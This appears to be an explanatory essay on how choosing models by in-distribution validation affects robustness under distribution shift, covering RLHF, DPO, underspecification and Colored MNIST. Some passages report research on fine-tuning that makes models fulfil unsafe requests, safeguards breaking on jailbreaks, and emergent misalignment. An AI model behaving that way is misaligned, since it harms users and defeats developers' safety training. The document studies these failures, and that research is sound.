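# Model selection by in-distribution validation and the robustness of alignment

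## How training pipelines choose a model, and the argument that the choice matters

Model selection is the step in machine learning at which developers decide which of several trained models to keep. Training usually produces several because developers repeat runs with different settings and save copies along the way. They then keep the candidate that scores best, usually on in-distribution (ID) validation, which measures how well each model does on held-back examples from the same source as the training data. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and researchers call the difference distribution shift. For language models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, the worry is that the candidate that scores best on familiar inputs may not be the one that behaves as intended on unfamiliar ones.

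### What a training run leaves open

A language model has many parameters that together assign probabilities to pieces of text. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures error on the training examples. The developer decides everything else, and four choices matter most here. The learning rate sets the size of each step. The random seed fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training, so choosing a checkpoint means choosing when to stop. The fourth choice, a coefficient written β, applies only to training on preferences and sets how strongly the training penalises departure from a reference model.

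Training can quickly produce many candidate models. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used 22 runs for one comparison of training methods and scored the model after every 100 steps of each run. The candidates can also differ considerably. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open language models, describes a reasoning model released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The institute then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as a new version. Between the two checkpoints, the score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while the score on a benchmark of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The institute ended the run because it was short of computing power, without having judged that the model had reached its best point.

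To compare candidates fairly, developers split their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, rank the candidates on the validation set, and estimate the winner's performance on the test set, which they don't use until the end. They need the test set because, when many candidates are compared, the winner's validation score is partly due to luck. For example, in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) set aside 10% of their preference data for final evaluation, then split the rest of each source into 75% for training and 25% for choosing checkpoints.

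A validation set can come from the same distribution as the training data even when the two are split more strictly than at random. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI split the prompts by user, so that no customer appeared in both the training and validation sets. But most of the prompts in both sets came from customers using the same web interface, so validating on them was still in-distribution validation.

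Rafailov and colleagues tested models under a real distribution shift, training them to summarise Reddit posts and then trying them on news articles. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their method's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time on Reddit but only 36% of the time on news. A rival method's win rate fell from 57% to 26%. Some of the drop may reflect better human summaries in the news data rather than worse model summaries. A Reddit validation set would have ranked the two methods correctly, but it would not have shown how far both win rates would fall on news.

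### The alignment pipeline, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which was used to train InstructGPT. The recipe has three stages, and each produces its own set of candidate models.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate these responses by raising the probability of each one. This stage used about 13,000 training prompts.

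The second stage trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred and a rejected member (36 pairs for nine responses). To turn pairs into a training signal, the researchers needed an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

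P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training then minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over all pairs, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Only differences in reward count.

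In the third stage the language model, now called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself, this process would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. So the objective contains a penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

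Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model (normally the SFT model), and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses from the policy, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

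The exact solution of this problem makes the role of β easy to see:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. With a very large β the exponent is close to zero and the policy stays where it started. With a very small β nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, right or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the rationale for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It has a cost, though. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, point out that a desirable response which the reference model almost never produces incurs an enormous penalty, so that training may fail to recover it however high its reward.

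Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy, which gives r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x). They then substituted this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs:

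L(π) = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

In DPO, β no longer multiplies an explicit penalty, but it still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. Suppose people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ nine times in ten, or odds of 9 to 1. A policy that fits this preference exactly must multiply the reference model's odds of y⁺ against y⁻ by 9^(1/β). That factor is about 1.6 at β = 5 and about 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. Actual training stops well short of an exact fit, but a smaller β still allows the same preference data to move the policy much further from the reference model.

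### What developers select on

Ouyang and colleagues used different criteria for different choices. For their main SFT models, they searched over seven learning rates at the two smaller model sizes and five at the largest, varied the number of passes through the data, and kept the candidate whose responses to validation prompts had the highest reward model score. They used this score rather than validation loss because it better predicted what human raters preferred. But for the SFT models that they used as starting points for reinforcement learning, they chose the learning rate by low validation loss. They used human ratings to choose β. Raters scored models trained with β at 0 and at 2 poorly, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. They also used the reward model's validation score to decide which of two researchers had written the better prompt for the GPT-3 baseline.

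The reward model score and the validation loss measure different things, but both use held-out data from the same sources as the training data. The final test mostly did too, since the main result was how often contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to prompts from held-out customers. The researchers also ran public benchmarks for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but only to evaluate finished models.

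DPO and related methods have no separate reward model, so developers need another score for choosing a checkpoint. Tamine and colleagues, who worked with small open models, use a form of preference accuracy. For each validation pair, they compute how much training has raised the preferred response's per-token log-probability and subtract the same quantity for the rejected response. A positive margin means that training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They keep the checkpoint with the largest share of positive margins, and break ties first by the gain in preference accuracy and then by the average margin. The validation pairs come from the same source the model is training on at that moment, which makes this a nearly pure case of ID selection.

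For their DPO runs, Cha and Cho select a checkpoint by preference margin, the gap in reward between accepted and rejected responses. These runs generate new pairs of responses during training, and an oracle model labels the better one in each pair. The margin first widened and then shrank sharply because the policy had begun to repeat a few nearly identical high-reward sentences, so they kept the checkpoint at the peak. For PPO, they looked for a high average reward before the spread of rewards collapsed, and they warn that selecting for maximum reward alone can mislead. The procedure uses no fixed validation set, but it does not test the model under distribution shift either, because every response continues the same one-word prompt and the same oracle supplies the training signal and judges the responses.

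In the best-documented large pipeline, the Olmo team selected models using benchmarks and informal "vibe-test" questions rather than a held-out slice of the training data. For SFT, they swept learning rates and picked candidate checkpoints by their results on benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat. They then put the vibe-test questions to each candidate, and the final model was a weighted merge of two checkpoints with different learning rates. For DPO, they swept learning rate and dataset size and chose in the same way. The team also removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the benchmarks.

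Whether such a suite counts as OOD is debatable. The team chose training data partly by its effect on the benchmark scores, so the data and the suite were developed together. The reinforcement learning prompts for instruction following even take some of their constraints from IFEval, one of the benchmarks in the suite. The suite therefore seems to be a broader target than a validation split, but still one the developers aimed at throughout. Safety accounts for one of the 17 scores in the main results table. The scores are also noisy. Repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of more than a point on two of the benchmarks, which is enough to make the ranking of close candidates unreliable.

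There is hardly any common practice for setting β. InstructGPT used 0.02, Tamine and colleagues used 0.1, and Cha and Cho used 0.7 in their language model experiments. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model was trained on, used 5 for a DPO run on Olmo 3. The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which they describe as common practice, and reported that this did not lead to over-optimisation, in which a higher learned reward past some point means lower true quality. The β values for DPO and PPO are not directly comparable, because the scale of the reward model matters in PPO. Some versions of the DPO loss also divide log-probabilities by response length, which calls for a larger β. Even so, developers have no default they could adopt without thought.

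### What counts as brittle alignment

Alignment is brittle when a model behaves as intended on the inputs its developers use for evaluation but fails to do so under distribution shift. Let A(π, D) be the share of inputs from distribution D on which policy π behaves as its developers intend. The alignment of π is brittle under a shift from D to D′ if A(π, D) is high on fresh inputs, A(π, D′) is much lower, and the developers intended the same behaviour on both distributions. How large the drop must be to count as brittle depends on the stakes. A drop of a few percentage points may be tolerable in a summariser but intolerable for refusals to help with weapons.

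The definition applies to a particular shift, so a model that is brittle under one shift can be robust under another. InstructGPT's training prompts were over 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, so a change in the inputs doesn't always break the behaviour. The definition also requires the intention to stay the same. If users in a new setting want something different from the assistant and it carries on as before, that is a gap in the developers' specification rather than brittleness.

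Brittleness is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so its score drops on new examples from the same source. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in their reward model, whose validation loss noticeably worsened when they trained it for several passes over the data. ID validation is meant to detect overfitting, but it cannot detect brittle alignment, because a brittle model by definition does well on new examples from the same source as its training data.

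A wrong training goal is a separate problem, because a model can meet it perfectly and still misbehave, even with no shift in the inputs. Ouyang and colleagues call the objective of predicting the next word on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following instructions helpfully and safely. In a milder case from their own project, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a model trained on those labels gives a helpful but harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, choosing a better checkpoint is unlikely to fix the problem, because the labels didn't reflect what the developers wanted.

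The two faults overlap in one case. A reward model may judge human-labelled pairs well and then overrate the strange responses that a policy produces late in training. The reward model has then failed under distribution shift, and the policy is being trained towards a wrong goal, because the reward it maximises no longer tracks what people want. It therefore helps to specify which model is under discussion.

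### The argument in five premises

The case that model selection matters for alignment runs as follows.

1. Pipelines select largely on ID scores. Developers compare checkpoints, learning rates, seeds and values of β by loss, reward or preference accuracy on data that resemble the training data, or on benchmarks towards which they have been building.

2. ID scores leave OOD behaviour open. One pipeline can return many models with equal ID scores and different OOD behaviour, a condition that researchers call underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, for example, trained sets of 25 reward models that were nearly level on validation data and disagreed elsewhere.

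3. Sometimes ID scores favour the model that is worse OOD. A model may rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data and stops doing so elsewhere. Reliance on it raises the ID score and lowers the OOD score, so the two goals conflict. This is misspecification.

4. The distribution does shift. Users bring prompts that the developers did not collect. Policy training also causes a shift of its own: as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, the reward model learns from a fixed set of human preferences, while alignment changes the responses that it has to score.

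5. Other criteria would choose better. Developers could score candidates on deliberately shifted data, on signals such as disagreement between models, or on direct tests of alignment, and would then more often keep a model whose good behaviour lasts.

The effect of ID selection on robustness depends on whether the third premise holds for the candidates that developers actually compare. If it doesn't, ID selection is random with respect to robustness, and a developer who compares a hundred equally good candidates should expect the same robustness as one who compares two. If it does, a more thorough search produces a more brittle model, because the more candidates the developer tries, the more consistently the one with the highest ID score relies on the spurious feature.

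## Underspecification: equal validation scores, different behaviour elsewhere

The second premise of the argument was that pipelines are underspecified, so ID scores do not determine OOD behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made the general case for it. Its simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the average time a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially, at the transmission rate minus one over the infectious period. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 1.3 with a one-day period. Both pairs therefore fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the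 outbreak, about 40% of the population is infectious under the first pair and about 3% under the second. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the arbitrary starting value of the fitting procedure determines which forecast the model produces.

### The set of equally good models

Let F be the set of models that a pipeline could return. Let R_ID(f) be the risk of model f, meaning its expected loss, on the training distribution, and let R_OOD(f) be its risk on some shifted distribution. For a small tolerance ε, the near-optimal models are

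F_ε = { f in F : R_ID(f) ≤ min R_ID + ε }

and the spread of OOD risk across them is

S_ε = max R_OOD(f) − min R_OOD(f), with f ranging over F_ε.

The pipeline is underspecified with respect to that shift if S_ε is large even though ε is small. D'Amour and colleagues describe the set less formally, as the models with "similar" risk. It makes sense to set ε to at least the smallest difference the validation set can reliably detect, since a developer cannot act on smaller differences.

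Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, measure the size of the set instead. They define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of all possible models, by volume, that have low training and validation risk but make different predictions on OOD inputs. Read literally, this definition is too strict because it requires every pair of models to disagree on almost every OOD input. Three or more yes-or-no classifiers cannot meet that requirement, since at least two of any three must agree on each input. The spread of predictions is easier to estimate than the size of the set, because a developer can train several models and compare them.

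### Structural mismatch is a different fault

A model can also fail under distribution shift because using the wrong feature improves its predictions on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may be based on information that isn't in the photograph. The model with the lowest ID risk therefore has to use the ink, and it will do badly on lesions that no doctor has yet marked. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and it is the conflict called misspecification in the third premise.

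To separate the two faults, let g be the model that the developer selects from F_ε. Its excess OOD risk over the best model in F is a sum of two parts:

R_OOD(g) − min over F of R_OOD = [ R_OOD(g) − min over F_ε of R_OOD ] + [ min over F_ε of R_OOD − min over F of R_OOD ]

The first bracket is how much is lost by picking the wrong near-optimal model, and a better selection rule could remove it. The second bracket is the same whichever near-optimal model the developer picks, so reducing it requires changing the data or the objective, or accepting a worse in-distribution score.

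Experiments can also help tell the two faults apart. Under a structural mismatch, identically trained models should fail in the same way, so if they fail to very different degrees, the pipeline is underspecified. If underspecification is the only problem, a fix need not reduce in-distribution performance. D'Amour and colleagues give a preliminary example from a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Its predictions depended partly on the time of day at which staff ordered tests, and the strength of this dependence varied between training runs. A version trained without timestamps did just as well on ordinary test data.

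### Fifty networks that differ only in seed

In their main experiments, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model many times, changing little besides the random seed, and then tested all the copies on shifted data. For computer vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that other researchers had trained on 300 million images. The BiT copies differed in seed and in how the fine-tuning initialised new weights.

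The shifted data came from ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to the ordinary test photographs, here at the highest intensity level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test set | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
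|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The increase was only two- or threefold on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the shift. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

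Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points. Nearly all of this loss was common to all 50, so even a perfect choice among them would have recovered only a small part of it. The larger network, with its much larger training set, recovered far more. D'Amour and colleagues argue that varying the seed covers only a small part of the set of near-optimal models, and conjecture that changing the learning rate, batch size or optimiser would reveal more of it. That is plausible, but in this experiment the seed was a minor cause of brittleness.

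### How much of the spread is noise

Fifty equally good models would still get different scores on a finite test set, because each would get some borderline images right by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found a way to subtract this noise. Suppose that a share p_i of all training runs classify test example i correctly. If a run's error on one example has no bearing on its errors on the others, the variance of the test score across runs is

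(1/n²) · Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

for a test set of n examples. Any variance beyond this means that some runs are truly better than others on the distribution behind the test set.

Jordan applied the method to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. The true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects. The copies were therefore even closer on ordinary images than their scores suggested, but their differences under shift were real. Jordan could not explain why the variance appears under shift.

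In another experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 small classifiers on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, ranked them on half of the test set and scored them again on the other half, where the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 points. A developer who reruns training and keeps the seed with the best validation score therefore gains almost nothing, even in distribution. One exception is fine-tuning the large version of BERT, a pretrained language model, which was so unstable on one task that the differences between runs were real, with a standard deviation of about two points. In such a case, a validation score can weed out the failed runs.

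Noise also weakens the evidence on correlation. The ResNet-50 copies had an observed standard deviation of 0.11 points on ordinary images. If their true standard deviation was close to Jordan's 0.034, only about a tenth of the variance in those scores was real. Even a perfect correlation between true ID and OOD quality would then have appeared as a correlation of about 0.3, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 models. This calculation is rough because the two networks differ, but it suggests that noise in the validation scores partly explains the missing correlation. That hardly helps developers, who still have to choose models by those noisy scores.

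### A medical case and a language case

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random initialisation at fine-tuning, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. A statistical test that allowed for the new camera's smaller sample (287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set) indicated that the extra variation was unlikely to be noise (one-sided p = 0.007).

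The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the versions, or how closely their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease. Their calibration was almost identical on all four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that had validated both versions on familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

To study gender stereotypes in language models, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone named by profession or to another person, and in which the wording alone determines the answer. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's prediction, and they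 correlated this effect with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others, a difference that could not be seen in their test accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts and rules that score the same

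The widest spread in language comes from an earlier study. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges whether the first sentence entails the second. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

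All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and any two gave the same answer on 93% of pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This works often enough in MNLI but fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, on those that swap subject and object.

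All the models also share some failures on the same test set. When the first sentence was passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") and the second reversed the roles ("the senators helped the managers"), no model got more than 4% right, so choosing among these 100 models could not have fixed the problem. On the swapped sentences, where the choice of model mattered a great deal, even the best model did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

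McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, and that the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one the network reaches. Later work supports this view. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that handled the word-overlap examples relatively well lie in a separate basin of the loss from those that failed on them. This suggests that the two groups learned different solutions to the training task, rather than one solution with random errors.

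An ID score is least informative when it is near its maximum. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate classical algorithms on small problems and tested them on larger ones. One task was to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. All the models reached 99.5% accuracy on problems of the training size. On larger problems, some scored about 60% and others about 80%, and the variation remained high even when the models started from the same initial weights.

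Checkpoints from a single run can differ in the same way. In the bridges task, a network has to find the connections whose removal would split a graph in two. During one run, OOD accuracy rose from around 30% to above 90% after ID accuracy was already almost perfect. A developer who stopped training when the validation score levelled off could have kept a checkpoint with OOD accuracy anywhere in that range.

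But a high score on one OOD test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Mahdavi and colleagues eventually built a model that scored 98% on the benchmark's larger graphs for the bridges task. They then made 1,000 pairs of two-cluster graphs. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the clusters. In the other, a second edge also joined them, so the first was no longer a bridge. The model classified both graphs correctly in only seven pairs, while random guessing would have been right in about 250. It had done well on the larger graphs because nearly all their bridges were of one easy kind.

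### Does the seed change how safe a model is?

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which other researchers had removed all safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Each checkpoint's harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that it fulfilled, as judged by another language model. Unsafe requests are OOD here because the fine-tuning data contained none.

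Fine-tuning made these models considerably more harmful in every setting, but how much more depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

Several factors besides training could have contributed to that range, including randomness in how a model picks its words, which is controlled by its temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated tests should agree and any differences between the five models come from the seed. At 0.7 the wording varies from one test to the next. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single model five times at 0.7, its score varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret the result. They give the range of 0.73 to 0.82 as an example of both kinds of randomness combined, so the seed does not account for all nine points.

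Sampling adds a standard deviation of at most two points to a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, so the scores of five equally harmful models would typically span up to 4.6 points. The observed range is about twice that, but it is also the largest among the 20 combinations of model, dataset and checkpoint tested at that temperature. The choice of seed probably does affect the score here, but by less than nine points.

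Temperature 0 doesn't remove every source of noise either. By Jordan's reasoning, a model may be lucky on these 440 requests and no safer on others, and the judging model also makes errors. Fraser and colleagues don't report in-distribution validation scores for the fine-tuning task. The five runs differ only in seed, so they would probably score about the same, but this is an assumption.

In a much larger experiment, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often their safeguards failed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* attributes 49% of the variance in failure rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training. Developers who vary only the fine-tuning seed are therefore choosing from a fairly narrow range, since much of what determines a model's safety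 is fixed before fine-tuning begins.

Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads to broad misbehaviour, is more mixed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with several seeds each and found the effect consistently across seeds in only two. The other ten may include models that never misbehaved with any seed, so the result does not show how often the outcome depended on the seed.

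Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, present evidence against a wide spread in alignment among models that fit the training data equally well. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach different solutions, but found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. If that holds more generally, all models that fit such data well are misaligned to a similar degree, so choosing among candidates won't help and the developer has to change the data.

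### A lottery is not a bias

When candidates tie on ID score, choosing among them is a lottery over OOD behaviour. It is tempting to conclude that ID selection makes models brittle, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that ID and OOD scores are jointly normal across candidates, with correlation ρ, and that the OOD scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a developer keeps the candidate with the best ID score out of n, its expected OOD score is

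μ + ρ · σ · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for n = 50.

For the 50 ResNet-50 copies tested on pixelated images, μ is 19.7% and σ is 2.4 points. If ρ is zero, the selected copy's expected accuracy is 19.7%, the same as that of a copy picked at random. A ρ of 0.2 would add about 1.1 points, and a ρ of −0.2 would subtract the same amount. Choosing by accuracy on pixelated images would add up to 5.4 points. Underspecification thus explains why a developer might miss a better available model, but ID selection favours brittle models only if ρ is negative.

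In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, ρ is mostly small and, if anything, positive. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI and ran 12 stress tests on them, including HANS. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and stress-test accuracy ranged from −0.07 to 0.43. It was clearly positive on three tests and not clearly different from zero on the others. The correlation was also small and positive (ρ = 0.135) for 1,000 simple genetic predictors of eye pressure, which they fitted to British volunteers and tested on people of other backgrounds. A possible exception is that, among models that rate how similar two sentences are, the more accurate ones relied slightly more on gender stereotypes, though the confidence interval reached zero.

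Teney and colleagues conclude that in-distribution performance cannot be used to select for out-of-distribution performance without further assumptions. This is right as a claim about what in-distribution data can guarantee. Selecting on in-distribution performance could still work passably on many actual shifts, but we would have to measure whether it does.

Even if the choice among models with equal validation scores is random and unbiased, there may be no robust model to choose, because each may have different weak points. Among the 100 BERT models, those that did well on one stress test were often unremarkable on another. D'Amour and colleagues also proved a similar result for a simplified neural network with random features. Any two such networks have the same in-distribution error, yet a small shift aimed at one of them can triple its error while barely affecting the other.

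A safety test result therefore applies to the checkpoint that was tested, not to every model trained with the same recipe. Suppose a developer tests one model, fixes a minor fault in the data, retrains with a new seed and releases the new model on the basis of the old test. The new model may have the same validation score but behave differently on the safety test, and the developer has not checked.

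## When validation accuracy tracks accuracy under shift, and when it opposes it

Candidates in a real search seldom tie on ID score, so the effect of keeping the top one on OOD score depends on ρ, the correlation between the two scores. Deriving the formula used above for the 50 copies of ResNet-50 shows when it can be trusted.

### What picking the best of N candidates does

Let X be a candidate's ID score, with mean ν and standard deviation τ across candidates, and let Y be its OOD score, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose that the N candidates are independent draws from a joint normal distribution in which X and Y have correlation ρ. The expected OOD score of a candidate with a given ID score then lies on a straight line:

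E[ Y | X ] = μ + ρ · σ · (X − ν) / τ

The developer keeps the candidate with the highest X. Its standardised ID score, (X − ν) / τ, is the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, and the expected value of that maximum is m(N). Because the developer looked only at ID scores, the line holds for the winner as well. The expected change in OOD score, compared with picking a candidate at random, is therefore

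ρ · σ · m(N)

For 20 candidates, m(N) is about 1.87. If σ is 2.4 points, as it was for the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images, ID selection raises accuracy under shift by about 3.1 points at ρ = 0.7, doesn't change it at ρ = 0, and lowers it by about 2.2 points at ρ = −0.5.

The ID spread τ does not appear in the result, so ID scores that differ by a tenth of a point can affect the expected loss as much as scores that differ by ten, provided that the validation set is large enough to rank them. If it isn't, noise pulls ρ towards zero, because ρ here is the correlation with the measured score. The expected loss grows slowly with the number of candidates N, because m(N) rises only from 1.16 for 5 candidates to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. At ρ = −0.5, going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected loss from 2.2 points to 3.9.

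The assumptions fail in several familiar situations. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so 20 of them offer less choice than 20 independent runs. OOD accuracy may also rise with ID accuracy and then fall. In that case ρ can be positive over the whole pool but negative among the top candidates, where the developer is choosing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a weak version of this pattern in how well image classifiers recognise unfamiliar inputs. Up to the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, more accurate models were better at it (rank correlation 0.38). Above that point they were very slightly worse (−0.08), a change that a single correlation over all the models did not show.

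The formula also does badly when the pool contains two distinct kinds of model, because selection then amounts to choosing a kind.

### Colored MNIST, where validation picks the wrong rule

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a task built so that the best in-distribution model fails under shift. A model must classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The designers flipped each label with 25% probability, so the digit's shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They then coloured every digit red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

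A model that uses only shape scores 75% in every domain. A model that uses only colour scores 90% and 80% in the two equally large training domains, so it averages 85% on ID validation data, but it scores 10% in the test domain. Selecting by ID validation accuracy therefore favours the colour model, which is 10 points more accurate on ID data but 65 points less accurate OOD.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, which makes the best ID policy easy to work out. When the bits disagree, the odds that colour is right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or about 65%, so the best ID policy is to follow colour every time. The error comes entirely from misspecification, so a larger validation set only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice. A model that follows colour on a random share q of the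 digits, and shape on the rest, scores 75 + 10q ID and 75 − 65q OOD. For every point it gains in validation, it loses 6.5 points in the test domain, so ρ across such models is −1.

A shift makes ID validation choose the wrong rule only if the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the alternative. Suppose that, in the same example, colour agreed with the label in 80% of test images. The colour rule's accuracy would drop from 85% to 80%, but it would still beat the shape rule's 75%, so ID validation would have chosen correctly. The choice would be wrong only if colour agreed with the label in fewer than 75% of test images.

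Changing the training data can also reverse the choice between the colour and shape rules. Adding a third domain of equal size in which colour agrees with the label 70% of the time leaves the colour rule with 80% ID accuracy, still higher than the shape rule's. If colour agrees only 20% of the time in the added domain, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 63%, below the shape rule's. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports experiments that fit this calculation. The accuracy of standard methods in their worst domain stayed far below their median accuracy with the first kind of added domain, but was much closer to it with the second.

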